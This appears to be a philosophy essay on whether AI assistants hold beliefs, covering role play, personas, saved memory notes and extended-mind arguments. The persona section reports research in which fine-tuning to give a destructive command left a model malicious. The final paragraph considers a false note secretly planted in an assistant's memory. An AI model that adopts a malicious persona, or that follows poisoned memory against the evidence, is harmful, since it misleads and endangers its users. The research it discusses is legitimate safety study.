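One conversation can contain several characters. On the role-play account that Shanahan and others have developed, a network trained on text by and about many kinds of people can continue a conversation as any of them might. Later training and instructions usually make it continue as a helpful assistant would. Shanahan suggests that treating this as role play lets people use words like "believes" fairly freely. Saying that the assistant believes the museum is on 53rd Street might then be like saying that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer.

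Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a swindler who misdirects tourists, and the swindler says that the museum, which is on 53rd Street, is on 42nd Street. The assistant need not believe this, and within the story the swindler doesn't either. If the tourist says he will try 53rd Street anyway, a convincing swindler will talk him out of it, so whatever writes the swindler's lines has to use the real address. When the role-play ends, the assistant will presumably still send the user's taxi to 53rd Street, so the belief that the museum is there seems to belong to whatever was playing the swindler.

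The assistant can order a real taxi, which a fictional character like Hamlet cannot do. Anyone who treats the assistant as just another part that the network plays, and its belief as fictional, still has to explain why the taxi goes to 53rd Street.

Birch thinks characters are only projections in the user's mind, partly because several models may help produce one character. Keeling and Street argue against this view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. If a character is a pattern in what a system does, it could persist when the underlying machinery changes, as an online shopping cart does.

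Beckmann and Butlin distinguish passing roles from personas, which are stable, recurring sets of dispositions that researchers can identify in the network's activity. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When the researchers then asked the model whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. Other researchers found a direction in the network's activity that made the model more malicious when they increased it and less so when they reduced it.

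Another persona is Aura, Chalmers's name for the supposedly conscious being that many people say has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin had a model read a conversation in which it gradually became like Aura, and then altered the stored numbers for its past replies. They asked it ten times who it was. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly because the network draws on its earlier activity.

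The difference between roles and personas matters for belief. Beckmann and Butlin report that models' internal representations of truth stayed largely the same when the models played historical figures, but changed more broadly after training that produced a malicious persona. So the swindler's lie probably doesn't change the museum belief, but a deeper change of persona might.

This leads Beckmann and Butlin to two other candidates. A mind might be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or it might be the mechanisms that produce that persona in every conversation with the same model. On the first view, a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. But if the tourist has shown the assistant the notice about 54th Street, Aura will have that information too. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the new mind's initial access to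 the old one's states is a drawback of this view. The conversation therefore seems a better candidate than the persona for holding the museum belief. Personas matter more to attitudes that change with them, such as the speaker's view of whether it is conscious.

On the second view, Aura is one mind across all its conversations, so if two users tell it conflicting things about the museum, it may believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who has different beliefs at different times. The comparison is weak, because a person who changes her mind has usually encountered a reason to give up her old belief, whereas in one conversation Aura has no access to what it was told in the other.

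In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein suggests that much talk of personas and role play comes from trying to find one set of beliefs for a whole model, when each conversation has its own. This removes the conflict between the two tourists' assistants, but it does not help when a persona changes halfway through a conversation, even though that change need not affect anything about the museum's address.

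### The model with its memory and tools

With a saved note about the museum's move, a model can give the new address in a conversation a month later. By then the earlier conversation is over and the weights still make 53rd Street the more likely answer, so if anything has believed all month that the museum is at the new address, it is the larger system that includes the note.

Goldstein and Lederman think instances usually end with their conversations because the next instance remembers nothing of them. Saved notes weaken this reason, but a page of facts connects a new instance only tenuously to an earlier conversation.

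The larger system may also be less unified. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" AI agent is often a group of instances running on several models. One instance might read the note and book a taxi to 54th Street while another, which never received the note, writes an itinerary that includes 53rd Street. The whole system has a settled belief about the museum only if it tends to notice and correct such conflicts.

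In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a system of this kind can be extended as Otto is. They built Digital Andy, which answers questions as Clark might, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and a database of 58 of Clark's publications, almost 980,000 words in total. They divided the texts into passages and used another model to turn each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a user asks a question, an app converts it into numbers in the same way, finds the closest passages, and gives them to GPT-3.5 with the question and an instruction to impersonate Clark.

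When Smart and colleagues asked "Who is Otto?", GPT-3.5 with its ordinary instructions talked about the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy correctly identified the man with the notebook. But GPT-3.5 also identified him without the database when told to impersonate Clark, so the information was probably already in its weights. Otto, by contrast, needs his notebook because he can't remember the address. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem. They also raise an agency problem. Otto decides to open his notebook, but Digital Andy's app does the searching and the model just receives the results. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended AI system.

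Neither problem applies to all machines. Even in Digital Andy, the database is not always redundant. GPT-3.5 did not know about Clark's cat, Lolo, without the database, and the system could answer a question about the cat only when the app searched individual paragraphs. A saved correction to the museum's address is not redundant either, because it contradicts the weights. The agency problem is less serious for assistants that decide when to search or consult their notes.

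### Could a stored note be the model's own belief?

Even if a database can extend a model's processing, it might not give the model beliefs. Smart and colleagues say it is far from clear that talk of belief is warranted for Digital Andy. They suggest that readers who dislike talk of belief can think of the search as extended computation instead, and an assistant's use of its notes could be seen the same way.

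Clark and Chalmers's argument starts from someone who already has beliefs. If nothing inside a model counts as a belief, adding text isn't enough to give it one, just as taping an address book to a calculator doesn't make the calculator believe that the museum is on 54th Street.

But a system could have beliefs as a whole without any of its parts having them first. Inga believes things, although no single region of her brain does. On a representationalist view, the saved note could be the representation, and the network could make the system use it to plan a route or order a taxi. An interpretationist could also credit the whole system with the belief if that best explains its behaviour. The note would then be part of the believer, so it would be misleading to say that it extends a mind that was already there.

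It is hard to find a case in which the stored note is a belief but nothing in the network ever becomes one. To use the note well, the network has to connect it with the right museum, draw conclusions from it, and weigh it against other sources. While doing this, it probably has an internal state that represents the museum as being on 54th Street and guides what the assistant does. On the accounts that make the note a candidate for a belief, that state would be a good candidate too.

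The note could still count as a belief between conversations, when the network isn't using it. Whether it does should depend partly on how the system treats its notes. Suppose someone secretly adds a note saying that the museum is on 42nd Street. If the assistant follows any note it finds, whatever the evidence, its notes are more like orders than beliefs. If it checks the museum's website and corrects the false note, it is treating its notes much more like beliefs.
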